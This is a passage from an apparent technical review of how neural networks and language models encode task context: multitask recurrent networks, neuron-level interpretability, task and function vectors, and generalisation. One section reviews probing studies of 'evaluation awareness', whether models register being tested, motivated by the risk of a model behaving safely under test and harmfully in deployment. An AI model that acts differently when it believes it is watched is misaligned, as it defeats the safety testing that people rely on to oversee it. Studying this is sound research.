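Some networks were trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, as Mante's monkeys did. Average accuracy was 87.2 per cent in both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered it by 36.4 points for motion and 3.6 for colour, and removing the colour block lowered it by 31.4 points for colour and 2.6 for motion. These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.28. A perfect score would be 1, but guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy in this task, so the largest expected drop is about 37 points. An index of 0.28 is therefore roughly three quarters of the practical maximum. Indices from tasks with different chance levels are not directly comparable.

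The main comparison used networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks like those described earlier for the 20-task networks. In one task, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to choose the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used the softplus activation function, which never goes below zero, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1.

| How the blocks were chosen | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
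|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, 74 per cent of units were specialised for one of the two tasks, and silencing one task's units was enough to impair that task selectively. In the tanh network, only 30 per cent were specialised, and silencing one task's units impaired the other task just as much. A search for a better set of units raised the index only to 0.08. The earlier work on 20 tasks had found few clusters in networks whose activation function levels off, as tanh does. Saha and colleagues show that at least some such networks still separate their tasks, though not by assigning them to separate units.

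The networks that judged motion or colour are more relevant to task context, because the same stimuli appear in both tasks. They also used tanh, and the index stayed near zero for every block size from 2 to 50 dimensions, both with units and with rotated axes. Only the general linear map separated the tasks, and it needed about 15 dimensions for each. By contrast, Flesch and colleagues' richly trained ReLU networks kept their two tasks at right angles and largely in separate units. The perpendicular arrangement is therefore one of several solutions, and searching only for perpendicular subspaces can miss the others.

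The same networks contain a trained counterpart of u3. The researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicts the context. It did so almost perfectly (R² above 0.999), but removing it at every time step changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent. Removing the single best direction for motion or colour had just as little effect. An additional explanation applies to context, because the context signal enters these networks afresh at every time step and acts on the units directly, so removing its trace from the stored activity does not remove the input. The result therefore shows that the networks can perform the task without that direction, but does not settle whether they need the context.

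The separation of motion and colour was also incomplete. Removing the residual block, which neither readout had used in training, lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both tasks. The index does not measure this shared part, so it can be high even if the two blocks do not contain everything the tasks need.

### Could a flexible map create the separation?

A general linear map can separate any two directions that are not parallel, provided it can stretch the space enough. Saha and colleagues' method might therefore find two separable tasks in any network. Their selection of results adds to this concern, because they regularly evaluated an approximation of the index during training and kept the version of the matrix that scored best.

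They answered with several controls. For each of ten motion-and-colour networks, they drew 100 random maps that stretched the space exactly as much as the learned one but in random directions. These gave an average index of 0.0009, against 0.261 for the learned maps. Refitting the maps after shuffling the target answers gave 0.010. This second control is more convincing because the shuffled maps went through the same optimisation as the real ones. Random maps are a weaker test, since few random directions matter much to either task.

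The method failed, as it should, on two pairs of tasks that share most of their computation. In one pair, the network chose the stronger of two stimuli, with or without a delay between them. In the other, it made the same choice either with no distraction or while ignoring a second input. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 for either pair in either type of network.

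Together, these controls make it unlikely that the separation is an artifact of the map. The last control also shows that an index of zero is not evidence that the layer lacks task information. A network may represent two tasks differently enough for a probe to distinguish them, yet perform both with the same mechanism, and the index would then be close to zero.

Saha and colleagues extended the method to pretrained models, separating content from style in image models and syntax from meaning in language models. In the image model Swin-Base, an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block did. When the blocks consisted of whole units, the ratio was only 1.1, and with randomly shuffled labels it stayed near 1 for every kind of map. Style was hard to separate in ResNets, a family of image models. These results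 are evidence about what the blocks encode, but they don't establish whether the models use that information. Testing that would mean removing the blocks and measuring behaviour, which the researchers name as the next step.

### Components that several tasks share

The failure on tasks with overlapping computations suggests that a whole task may be the wrong thing to look for. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* proposes a smaller component, the dynamical motif. With a constant input, a recurrent network's activity often settles at a fixed point, where it stops changing. A ring of fixed points can store a direction, because the activity stays wherever on the ring it lands. A dynamical motif is a recurring arrangement of this kind, together with the way activity moves near it.

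They trained one network on two memory tasks. In both it saw a stimulus, waited, and then responded, either in the direction of the stimulus or in the opposite one. To compare the tasks, the researchers blended their rule inputs:

input = (1 − α) × rule for task 1 + α × rule for task 2

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and located the fixed points at each step. The fixed points moved smoothly from one task's positions to the other's. If the two tasks relied on unrelated mechanisms, fixed points should have vanished and new ones appeared along the way.

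The rule took effect while the stimulus was on. An unstable fixed point lay between two stable ones, and a small shift in the unstable point's position sent the activity towards a different stable point in each task. From then on, both tasks used the same ring to hold the direction of the response. A network almost ten times larger, trained without noise, also reused motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

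Whether a network's activity reveals the task context can therefore depend on when it is measured. During the stimulus, the position of the activity reveals which task applies. Later, the network stores the planned response, using the same mechanism for both tasks. Removing the ring should harm every task that needs a memory, so it would never produce a double dissociation between the two memory tasks, but it could produce one between tasks with and without a delay. In networks whose units could not go below zero, clusters of units implemented the motifs, which agrees with the softplus results above, where silencing units was enough.

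### Removing a feature instead of a unit

Redundancy creates a similar problem in language models. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, trained a 125-million-parameter model in which some units compute "A and B" or "A and not B", which makes them easier to interpret. One unit in the first layer distinguished function words and punctuation, such as "the" and the comma, from content words such as names. Removing that unit's output changed the model's loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Taken alone, this would suggest that the model does not use the distinction.

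Oskin then removed, across all units, the direction in the layer's output that separates the two kinds of word. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction did. Removing the direction for a second feature, the boundary between sentences, raised it 228 times as much. The model used both features but spread them over many units, so losing one unit had little effect.

The factors somewhat overstate the case. A random direction in a layer with 768 dimensions carries very little of the activity, so removing it does almost no harm, and any direction with substantial activity would look important by comparison. A random direction carrying as much activity would be a fairer control. The features are also properties of words, not tasks, and the architecture is unusual. Still, the unit and the direction come from the same layer of the same model, and the contrast between them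 is hard to explain without redundancy.

### The case for single neurons

Other researchers have recently argued that the field gave up on single neurons too early. Their evidence comes from the MLPs of language models. The MLP is the part of each layer that expands a token's vector into thousands of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds the neurons' combined output to the residual stream.

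Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons the model Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Each example was the beginning of a sentence, such as "The parents", paired with a version in which the number of the subject changed. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for "are" over "is", using 300 pairs for each type of sentence, and evaluated the top neurons on 40 others. A set of neurons, or circuit, has to pass two tests:

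faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with no neurons) / (full score − score with no neurons)

completeness = (score without the circuit − score with no neurons) / (full score − score with no neurons)

"No neurons" means that every neuron is fixed at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values, which matched the results from sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to re-express a model's activity as a larger set of features that are mostly inactive.

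Earlier work had obtained much worse results for units, probably because, according to Arora and colleagues, it tested the coordinates of the MLP's output, where circuits needed about 100 times as many components. In the example network, a ReLU acts on h1 to h4 one at a time. Rotating them before the ReLU would change what the network computes, so training may favor aligning features with individual units. Nothing acts on u1 to u4 one at a time, so later weights can undo any rotation of them, and their axes have no special status. An MLP's neurons resemble h1 to h4 in this respect, and its output resembles u1 to u4.

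The same study found a neuron with a task-like role. On 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", it seemed to make the model name a capital. Changing its activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. One neuron can therefore sometimes control which of two related questions a model answers.

However, a small circuit does not guarantee separable tasks. In the rotated example, u2 alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so by size it is a better circuit than the four units it replaced, but both tasks share it.

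In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the common belief in superposition rests on a misreading of the early evidence. Superposition is the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, another 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. These estimates count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neurons that appear to mix unrelated concepts often turn out to have acquired related ones in stages. For example, a neuron for "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

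Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what counts as one job. The essay is presented as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

A more direct test came from Anthropic's fellows programme a month later. Most earlier studies had described neurons by the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron adds to the model's output, and checked their conclusions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron was active both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. These inputs look unrelated, but the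 neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which represented something related to the fact, and they did not find single neurons that carried whole facts. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So a combination of units still tends to work better than the best single neurons for reading a variable.

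### How far the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement disappears once one separates what a neuron represents from how much the network relies on it. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons can be readable while facts are spread over many of them. Oskin reports a readable unit whose removal had almost no effect. These results are compatible, and both are evidence against judging a feature's importance by removing one neuron.

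Saha and colleagues' results for language models are also weaker evidence against specialised single neurons than they look. They used a late layer's activity averaged over all the tokens of a sentence, not the neurons inside the MLPs. If Arora and colleagues are right about which axes are special, we would expect to find few specialised units in those coordinates. This does not explain the results for the tanh networks, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and the units still did not divide the tasks. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that tanh is almost linear for small inputs, so if a network's activity stays small, the nonlinearity does little to align features with units.

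Researchers still disagree about how much of a large model can be understood neuron by neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse and predictable. In one model they kept only the most active 7.8 per cent of the selected neurons for each token, and the loss rose by 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but their number grew about twentyfold. A single prediction may therefore depend on too many neurons to examine, even if each one has a clear meaning.

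These language model experiments don't settle how neurons represent task context, because none of them held the stimulus fixed while changing the task. Arora and colleagues' sentence pairs differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, but the task is subject-verb agreement in both sentences. Their ranking would therefore miss a neuron that encoded only the task, and so would Han and colleagues' attribution.

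## Task context inside large language models

A language model gets its task context from an instruction or solved examples somewhere in the prompt, not from an input reserved for the task cue. Each token has its own vector at each layer, so researchers have to find both the token and the layer that represent the task.

In the prompt "a → A, f → F, c →", the stimulus is the last letter, called the query, and the examples supply the task context. Any query can easily be paired with different examples. The query "c" should give "C" after these examples and "d" after "a → b, f → g". The final arrow is the same token in both prompts, so any difference in its activity must come from the examples, through attention. Most of the experiments below therefore focus on the last token before the answer.

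### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, asked whether a model compresses its examples into one vector that contains the task but not the answer. They tested this by moving the vector to another prompt:

1. Write a prompt with examples of a task and a dummy query, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
2. Run the model and copy the activity of the final arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
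3. Run the model on the real query without any examples: "Corn →".
4. At layer L, overwrite the arrow's activity with the task vector and let the remaining layers finish.

The dummy query keeps the answer for "Corn" out of the vector. The same procedure would fail in the example network because its hidden layer holds the cue and the stimulus together, so copying that layer would also copy the answer to the dummy query. A language model keeps "Corn" at its own token, where later layers can still read it.

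Hendel and colleagues tested seven models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 tasks, including translation, grammar and factual knowledge. The inserted vector preserved about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that the models reached with examples. With neither examples nor a vector, their accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent. The transfer worked best in the middle layers. Vectors from 50 different sets of examples and dummy queries clustered by task, so they did not depend much on the particular examples.

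In another test, the prompt kept its examples but received the vector of a conflicting task. When the examples showed the last item of a list being picked and the vector came from the task of picking the first, the model output the first item in 78 per cent of cases. The overwriting erased whatever the examples had contributed to the arrow up to that layer, so the result shows that later layers mostly don't rebuild the task from the examples.

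### Function vectors

A task vector contains everything at one token in one layer. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that bring the task information there:

1. For each head, average its output at the final token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate it.
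3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and compute the indirect effect: P(correct answer) with the replacement minus P(correct answer) without it.
4. Average this effect over tasks and prompts, and keep the heads with the largest values.
5. For each task, add up the average outputs of these heads. The sum is the function vector.

If replacing a head's output raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.10 to 0.25, the head's indirect effect is 0.15. In the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, Todd and colleagues kept 10 of the 448 heads. These heads mostly attended to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues used the same heads for every task, so the heads' combined output represented the task, not which heads were active.

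The researchers then added the function vector to the final token's activity about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no intervention | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average activity of a layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
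| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no intervention | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B), function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The function vector worked much better than the layer's average activity, especially when the prompt contained no examples. It also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with the antonym of x in 1.5 per cent of cases without the antonym vector and in 55.2 per cent with it.

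Adding the vector in late layers had little effect. If the vector simply raised the probability of certain answers, adding it there should work as well as adding it in early layers. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers further computation in the layers that follow, which makes it more like a cue than an answer.

### Reading the task and transferring it

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) compared where in a prompt a probe can read the task with where the model's activity can restore it. They used Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and 14 simple tasks. In four, the model had to give an antonym, a capital city, a French translation or the company behind a product. In the others, it had to pick a word from a list by its position or category, give the length of a word, or count or locate the colours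 or fruits among three words.

Each example had a question marked "Q:" and an answer marked "A:". These formatting tokens appear in every task, so the researchers could compare the same token across tasks. They trained a linear probe for each layer and token position to identify the task. They used 100 recordings per task and held out a quarter for testing. Random guessing would be correct 7 per cent of the time.

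The transfer test copied a token's activity to the matching token in a prompt without examples and counted the outputs that exactly matched the correct answer. The best layer for each task was chosen on 50 queries, and the remaining queries were used for the test.

Once the prompt contained a complete example, the probe could identify the task almost perfectly from every type of formatting token. Transfer, however, worked reliably only from the colon just before the answer, and it worked best in the middle layers of all three models. Transfer from the other formatting tokens restored almost no accuracy in most tasks. Li and colleagues call this representation "just-in-time" because it forms where the model is about to answer.

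A probe could identify some tasks from their vocabulary alone, since only one task is about countries. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the probe test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, and accuracy stayed high. This control is useful but incomplete, because some of the nine tasks differ in the number of words in the list or the answer. A probe using only those lengths could sort the tasks into five groups and reach 56 per cent accuracy.

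The researchers also varied the number of examples from 0 to 32. In 12 of the 14 tasks, the transferred vector improved roughly in step with the model's ordinary performance, so the models had condensed evidence from many examples into a single token. The exceptions were counting colours and counting fruits. The models became much better at both with more examples, but even after 32, the vector restored less than half of that accuracy in all three models.

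Counting may transfer poorly because it requires intermediate results that a single vector does not hold. Or the vector may contain the task but fail to restart the necessary computation, or overwriting a middle layer may erase results from earlier ones. In Qwen3, a second family of models, counting still transferred poorly when function vectors were added instead of overwriting the layer. Translation into French and picking the first of five words also transferred poorly there, so which tasks transfer depends partly on the model.

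The readable and transferable representations overlap. In the largest Gemma model, classifiers trained only on "Q", "A" and line breaks also identified the task from the final colon. They made no errors on most types of task and were 81 per cent accurate on list operations. When the researchers copied activity from the colon after "Q" to the final colon, it partly restored performance in some tasks. A token that fails the standard transfer test may therefore still contain usable task information that the model doesn't use from that position to answer.

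A task vector can encode only one part of a longer answer. Some prompts required a different operation on each word, such as the antonym of the first, the capital of the second and the French for the third. The vector from the final colon restored only the first operation. Task information for the next operation formed at the comma before its answer. Inserting the activity of the matching comma restored 30 to 46 per cent accuracy on that answer in the Gemma models, while inserting the colon's activity there restored less than 1 per cent.

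All these results depend on moving one token's activity at one layer. A representation spread over several tokens or layers could support the task and still fail this test.

### What one vector can carry

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted task vector works like a single example, formed as a weighted sum of the original examples. They derive this for transformers with linear attention, a simplified form that is easier to analyse. If the combined example has input p and output q, the prediction for a query x is proportional to

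prediction = q (p · x)

The dot product p · x is a single number, so every prediction points along q, and the query can change only the prediction's length and sign.

Such a rule can't perform most tasks that run in both directions, such as turning "a" into "A" and "A" into "a". Both outputs would have to lie along q, so the vectors for "a" and "A" would be multiples of each other. Applying the rule twice must also return the original letter, which is possible only if the two vectors are equal or exactly opposite.

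Dong and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell lists the accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, followed by the accuracy with a task vector instead.

| Task | One direction | Reverse direction | Both directions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 1.00 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Singular to plural | 0.88 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.51 |
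| English to Italian | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.70 / 0.47 |

With letters, the vector usually led to the right letter, but its case was random. As the theory predicts, the limit did not apply to two tasks, copying and antonyms. In copying, the input and output are equal, and the vector reached 0.98. In the antonym task, they are roughly opposite, and the vector reached 0.73, compared with 0.83 for examples.

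The proof does not apply directly to a real model, whose later layers are nonlinear. The extraction procedure may also contribute to the failure. A dummy query is either lower or upper case, so the vector may encode only the direction of conversion that the dummy required, which would also produce about 50 per cent accuracy. Using several vectors helped a little. With four examples in the prompt, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 67.2 per cent on two-way tasks without an inserted vector, 70.4 per cent with one and 72.5 per cent with a vector at every arrow.

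### Familiar tasks and new ones

A model may recognise a task from its training or have to work out a new one. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) separated these two cases in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* by training small transformers on sequences from known sources. In one experiment, each task was a biased die and the model had to predict the next roll. In another, each task was a Markov chain, a table of the probabilities that one symbol follows another. In the third, each task was a linear regression problem.

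They define a task vector as the average activity under one task, after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. This is the cue part from the decomposition of a crossed design. In most layers, the activity after a long context was close to

activity = overall mean + task vector + part for the current token

which means that the interaction between task and token was small. For the dice, it never exceeded 1.3 per cent of the variance explained by task and token. For the Markov chains, it rose from under 0.1 per cent in the first layer to 51 per cent in the last. Unlike the next roll, which depends only on the die, the next symbol depends on the chain and the current symbol together, so predicting it requires an interaction.

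With less context, the activity was a weighted average of the task vectors. After a few rolls, the weights might be 0.7 for die 1, 0.2 for die 2 and 0.1 for die 3. These weights closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the dice given the rolls so far. When Yan and colleagues replaced the weights with random ones, the model's predictions moved towards those for the new mixture, so the vectors affected the output.

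A mixture of known dice can't match every new die. To study new tasks, the researchers trained models on three common tasks, drawn with a combined probability of 90 per cent, and a varying number of rare ones. With enough rare tasks, the models learned to estimate a new task from the context, for example by how often each face had come up. In these models, the activity for new tasks lay nearly at right angles to the vectors of the common tasks.

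To test whether the models used these directions, Yan and colleagues subtracted the activity along them and measured how much of the benefit of context disappeared. A loss of 100 per cent means the context no longer helps, and a greater loss means the model does worse than it would with no context.

| Experiment | Directions subtracted | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
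| Dice | task vectors | 211% | 12% |
| Dice | directions for new tasks | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | task vectors | 132% | 13% |
| Markov chains | directions for new tasks | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | task vectors | 84% | −1% |
| Regression | directions for new tasks | 3% | 85% |

This is a double dissociation between two ways of inferring a task, not between two tasks. For the new-task directions, the researchers subtracted more than the whole component, so the effect sizes don't cleanly measure how much the intact network relies on those directions, but the selectivity of the effects is harder to dismiss.

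The evidence from pretrained language models is weaker, because Yan and colleagues did not intervene on them. They examined 12 models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as finding antonyms. With one exception, they found a similar arrangement, clearest in the middle layers. Examples of a familiar task moved the activity towards that task's vector, while the activity for unnatural variants of the tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to these vectors.

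### Instructions and examples

The instruction "Map a country to its capital city" and a list of countries with their capitals specify the same task. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, tested whether the two prompts also produce the same function vector. Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, they replaced it with text that did not describe the task: unrelated sentences, instructions for other tasks, or word sequences to which the model assigned the same probability as the instruction.

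The experiments used 50 data sets and mainly Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Vectors from instructions raised accuracy on bare queries from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models. However, the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had seven heads in common in the 3-billion models and only four in the 8-billion models. An 8-billion model has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average. The overlap is far above chance, but most of the heads differ.

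Heads found with instructions still produced fairly useful vectors when Davidson and colleagues recorded their activity on examples. Heads found with examples usually worked less well when recorded on instructions. Instruction vectors also worked much better in models trained to follow instructions than in base models, while vectors from examples worked in both.

Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one alone, which suggests they carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the gain came from a stronger intervention. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method cannot rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model. Different heads could also write similar information to the residual stream. In the heads that both kinds of prompt shared, activity became more similar in later layers.

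A probe trained to detect a task should be tested on both new instructions and prompts that convey the task through examples.

### Does a model register that it is being tested?

The difference between being tested and serving a user matters particularly for safety, because a model that behaved differently in the two contexts could pass a safety test and still cause harm in use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell these contexts apart evaluation awareness, and many look for it with probes.

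Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. At each of the model's 80 layers, they built probes from six sets of contrasting prompts. The prompts in one pair both asked whether the model knew it was being evaluated and differed only in the answer, yes or no. Each probe was the difference between the model's average activity on the two kinds of prompt.

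They scored the probes on a collection of prompts labelled as testing or deployment. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 at layer 24, but its training data came from the same collection. A probe built from separate data reached 0.816 at layer 23. Prompt length alone gave 0.584, and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so the probes are unlikely to rely on a very simple shortcut. Choosing the best layer on the test collection inflates the probes' scores somewhat.

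The separately trained probe also classified most prompts from three sets of deception tests as test-like: 100 per cent of those about insider trading, 94 per cent of those about deliberate underperformance and 81 per cent of those involving role play. It classified 37 per cent of the prompts in a fourth set this way. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model represents such tests as artificial.

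Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar signal in six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator. The test set contained 100 real user prompts and 100 prompts from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe at the best layer reached an AUROC above 0.7, but at some layers the AUROC fell below 0.5, where the probe ranked the prompts the wrong way round. In two Olmo models, the signal was already present before instruction training and grew stronger with it. The signal hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested, with rank correlations below 0.19 at every layer.

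These scores may partly reflect the format of the prompts. Devbunova found this confound in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using a crossed design. The probe trained on the usual data misclassified user requests in benchmark format as evaluations about equally often at every layer reported, from 8 to 31, so choosing a different layer would not have helped.

The same probe classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations. This is hard to compare with Nguyen and colleagues' apparently opposite result because the models, probes and prompts all differed. Many prompts in the safety benchmarks are plain harmful requests, while the deception tests include scripted scenarios. Sensitivity to the form of a prompt could explain both results.

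*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* tested how much a probe depends on the wording that presents a prompt as a test. It combined six wordings that presented a prompt as an evaluation with six that presented it as ordinary use, and placed identical task text inside each. Two probes from the same pair of wordings but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Probes from different pairs of wordings had an average similarity of 0.37. They shared some information, but most of each probe was specific to its wording.

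Sensitivity to wording undermines comparisons between models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that larger models separate the two contexts better, with a correlation of 0.60 across 15 models. In the wording experiment, which used the same four Qwen models for all 36 pairs of wordings, the correlation between probe score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. The published correlation fell only to 0.56 after a correction for choosing the best layer, but nobody has repeated that study with other wordings.

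Claims about depth are also uncertain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the best probe layer across 35 models was a median of 46 per cent of the way through the network. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, reported that in two model families the best layer moves from late in small models to early in large ones. The wording study reanalysed Manek's data and found that many layers scored almost equally well. Randomly resampling the test prompts moved the best layer across 26 per cent of the network in the median model and 83 per cent in the most extreme case.

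It also randomly swapped the labels within the prompt pairs that Manek had used to build the probes, which removed any consistent information about evaluation. The resulting probes still scored 70 to 116 per cent of the published values for four models. Each score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, in either direction, at any layer, so even a probe built from random labels could score well by chance.

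The ranking of the models changes with the wording, so adding more test prompts would not make it reliable. *A Probe Direction* estimates that a reliable ranking requires averaging over about nine pairs of wordings, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

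## Whether task encoding predicts generalisation

Suppose a network has learned to judge colour and respond with the index finger, and to judge shape and respond with the middle finger. It then has to judge colour and respond with the middle finger, a combination it wasn't trained on. If one part of a layer encodes the feature to judge and another part encodes the finger, each part only needs to take values it has taken before, so the network might perform the new task without training. This is the main reason to expect that a layer that encodes task components separately will help the network generalise, meaning perform untrained tasks accurately. In experiments, some networks with separate codes generalise well and others fail completely.

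### Separate and combined codes

The alternative is a combined code, in which every combination of cues has its own unrelated pattern of activity. With four sensory and four motor cues, a separate code needs 8 patterns and a combined code needs 16. In a combined code, a new task has no pattern yet, so nothing the network has learned about the task's components carries over.

The advantage of a combined code is stability, the accuracy a network keeps on old tasks after learning new ones. For example, a network might learn to press left for red with the index finger, then to press right for red with the middle finger. With a separate code, both tasks use the same connections from colour to direction, so learning the second task overwrites the first, whereas a combined code gives each task its own connections.

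The tasks of Zhang and colleagues never conflict in this way, because the rule linking a feature to "left" or "right" is the same for every finger. A network with a perfect separate code would already perform the new tasks, so it would make few errors and training would change its weights little. This design favours separate codes and makes generalisation and stability likely to rise together. High stability is therefore not independent evidence that separate codes are beneficial.

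### Accuracy on new and old tasks

Zhang and colleagues trained each network on a first set of tasks and tested it on a second set without feedback to measure generalisation. They then trained it on the second set and tested it again on the first to measure stability. A response counted as correct only if both the finger and the direction were right.

In the grid of three sensory and three motor cues, all networks scored between 23 and 25 per cent on new tasks after training on three tasks. After training on six, the plain network reached 49 per cent, while the gated and concatenating networks, which the researchers call attention-based, reached 66 to 95 per cent. The plain network's score is hard to interpret because a network would score 50 per cent if it always chose the right finger but chose the direction at random, or if it always chose the right direction but the right finger only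 half the time.

The table gives the results for the 16-task grid. Two tasks are linked if they share a cue. A set of tasks is linked if shared cues connect all its tasks and every cue in the grid appears in at least one of them.

| First training set | New tasks, plain | New tasks, attention-based | Old tasks, plain | Old tasks, attention-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 44% | 54–81% | 71% | 85–93% |
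| 12 tasks | 66% | 76–95% | 88% | 96–98% |
| 8 tasks, linked | 38–43% | 54–88% | 57–73% | 89–98% |
| 8 tasks, not linked | 0–16% | 0–65% | 1–52% | 15–90% |

The attention-based networks, which separated the two cues more clearly in their early layers, were also more accurate on new tasks. They separated the cues better after training on 8 or 12 tasks than on 4. But the plain network's accuracy on new tasks also rose, from 44 to 66 per cent, when it was trained on 12 tasks instead of 8, even though none of its layers ever separated the cues clearly. Generalisation can therefore improve without the kind of separation that the cosine score was meant to detect.

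### Linked and unlinked training tasks

Larger training sets are also more likely to be linked. If each cue is a point and each training task is a line joining a sensory cue to a motor cue, a set is linked when every cue can be reached from every other along the lines. Connecting eight points takes at least seven lines, so four tasks cannot link the eight cues of the larger grid, and three tasks cannot link the six cues of the smaller one. All the smallest training sets were therefore unlinked, so comparing them with larger sets cannot separate the effect of linking from the effect of the number of tasks.

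Zhang and colleagues separated the two by keeping the number of tasks at eight and comparing two linked sets with two unlinked ones. Accuracy was much higher for the linked sets, as the last two rows of the table show, but the layers' cue sensitivity was almost the same.

Part of this difference has a simpler cause. In one of the unlinked sets, two of the four motor cues never appeared, so the networks could not learn which fingers those cues stood for. This probably explains the scores of zero. The higher scores, 16 per cent for the plain network and up to 65 per cent for the attention-based ones, would then come from the other unlinked set. They are still below most scores for linked sets.

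The researchers also compared all 17 distinct linked sets of eight tasks, measuring how closely linked each set was by the average number of lines between two cues, which ranged from 2 to 2.64. In three of the four attention-based networks, accuracy on new tasks fell as this distance grew (correlations of −0.73 to −0.97), while the fourth stayed close to its maximum accuracy throughout. The plain networks showed no reliable trend on new tasks, but they forgot less when the cues were further apart (correlations of 0.69 and 0.76). Sharing components seems to cause interference in a network that cannot select between them, as the trade-off predicts.

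In their results section, Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage of the attention-based networks to their more separable codes. In the discussion, they are more cautious and accept that separation, as measured by the cosine score, is not sufficient. Linking the tasks changed accuracy by tens of percentage points but barely changed the score, so something other than the score must account for the difference in accuracy. The codes may also have differed in their cue-stimulus interaction, which the score ignores.

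The evidence that separation helps is correlational, because the architecture and the number of training tasks each changed both separation and accuracy, and no experiment varied separation alone. The existing data would allow a somewhat better test, since each condition has 50 training runs. One could check whether, among networks with the same architecture and training tasks, those with clearer separation were more accurate on new tasks.

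### Adding up familiar parts

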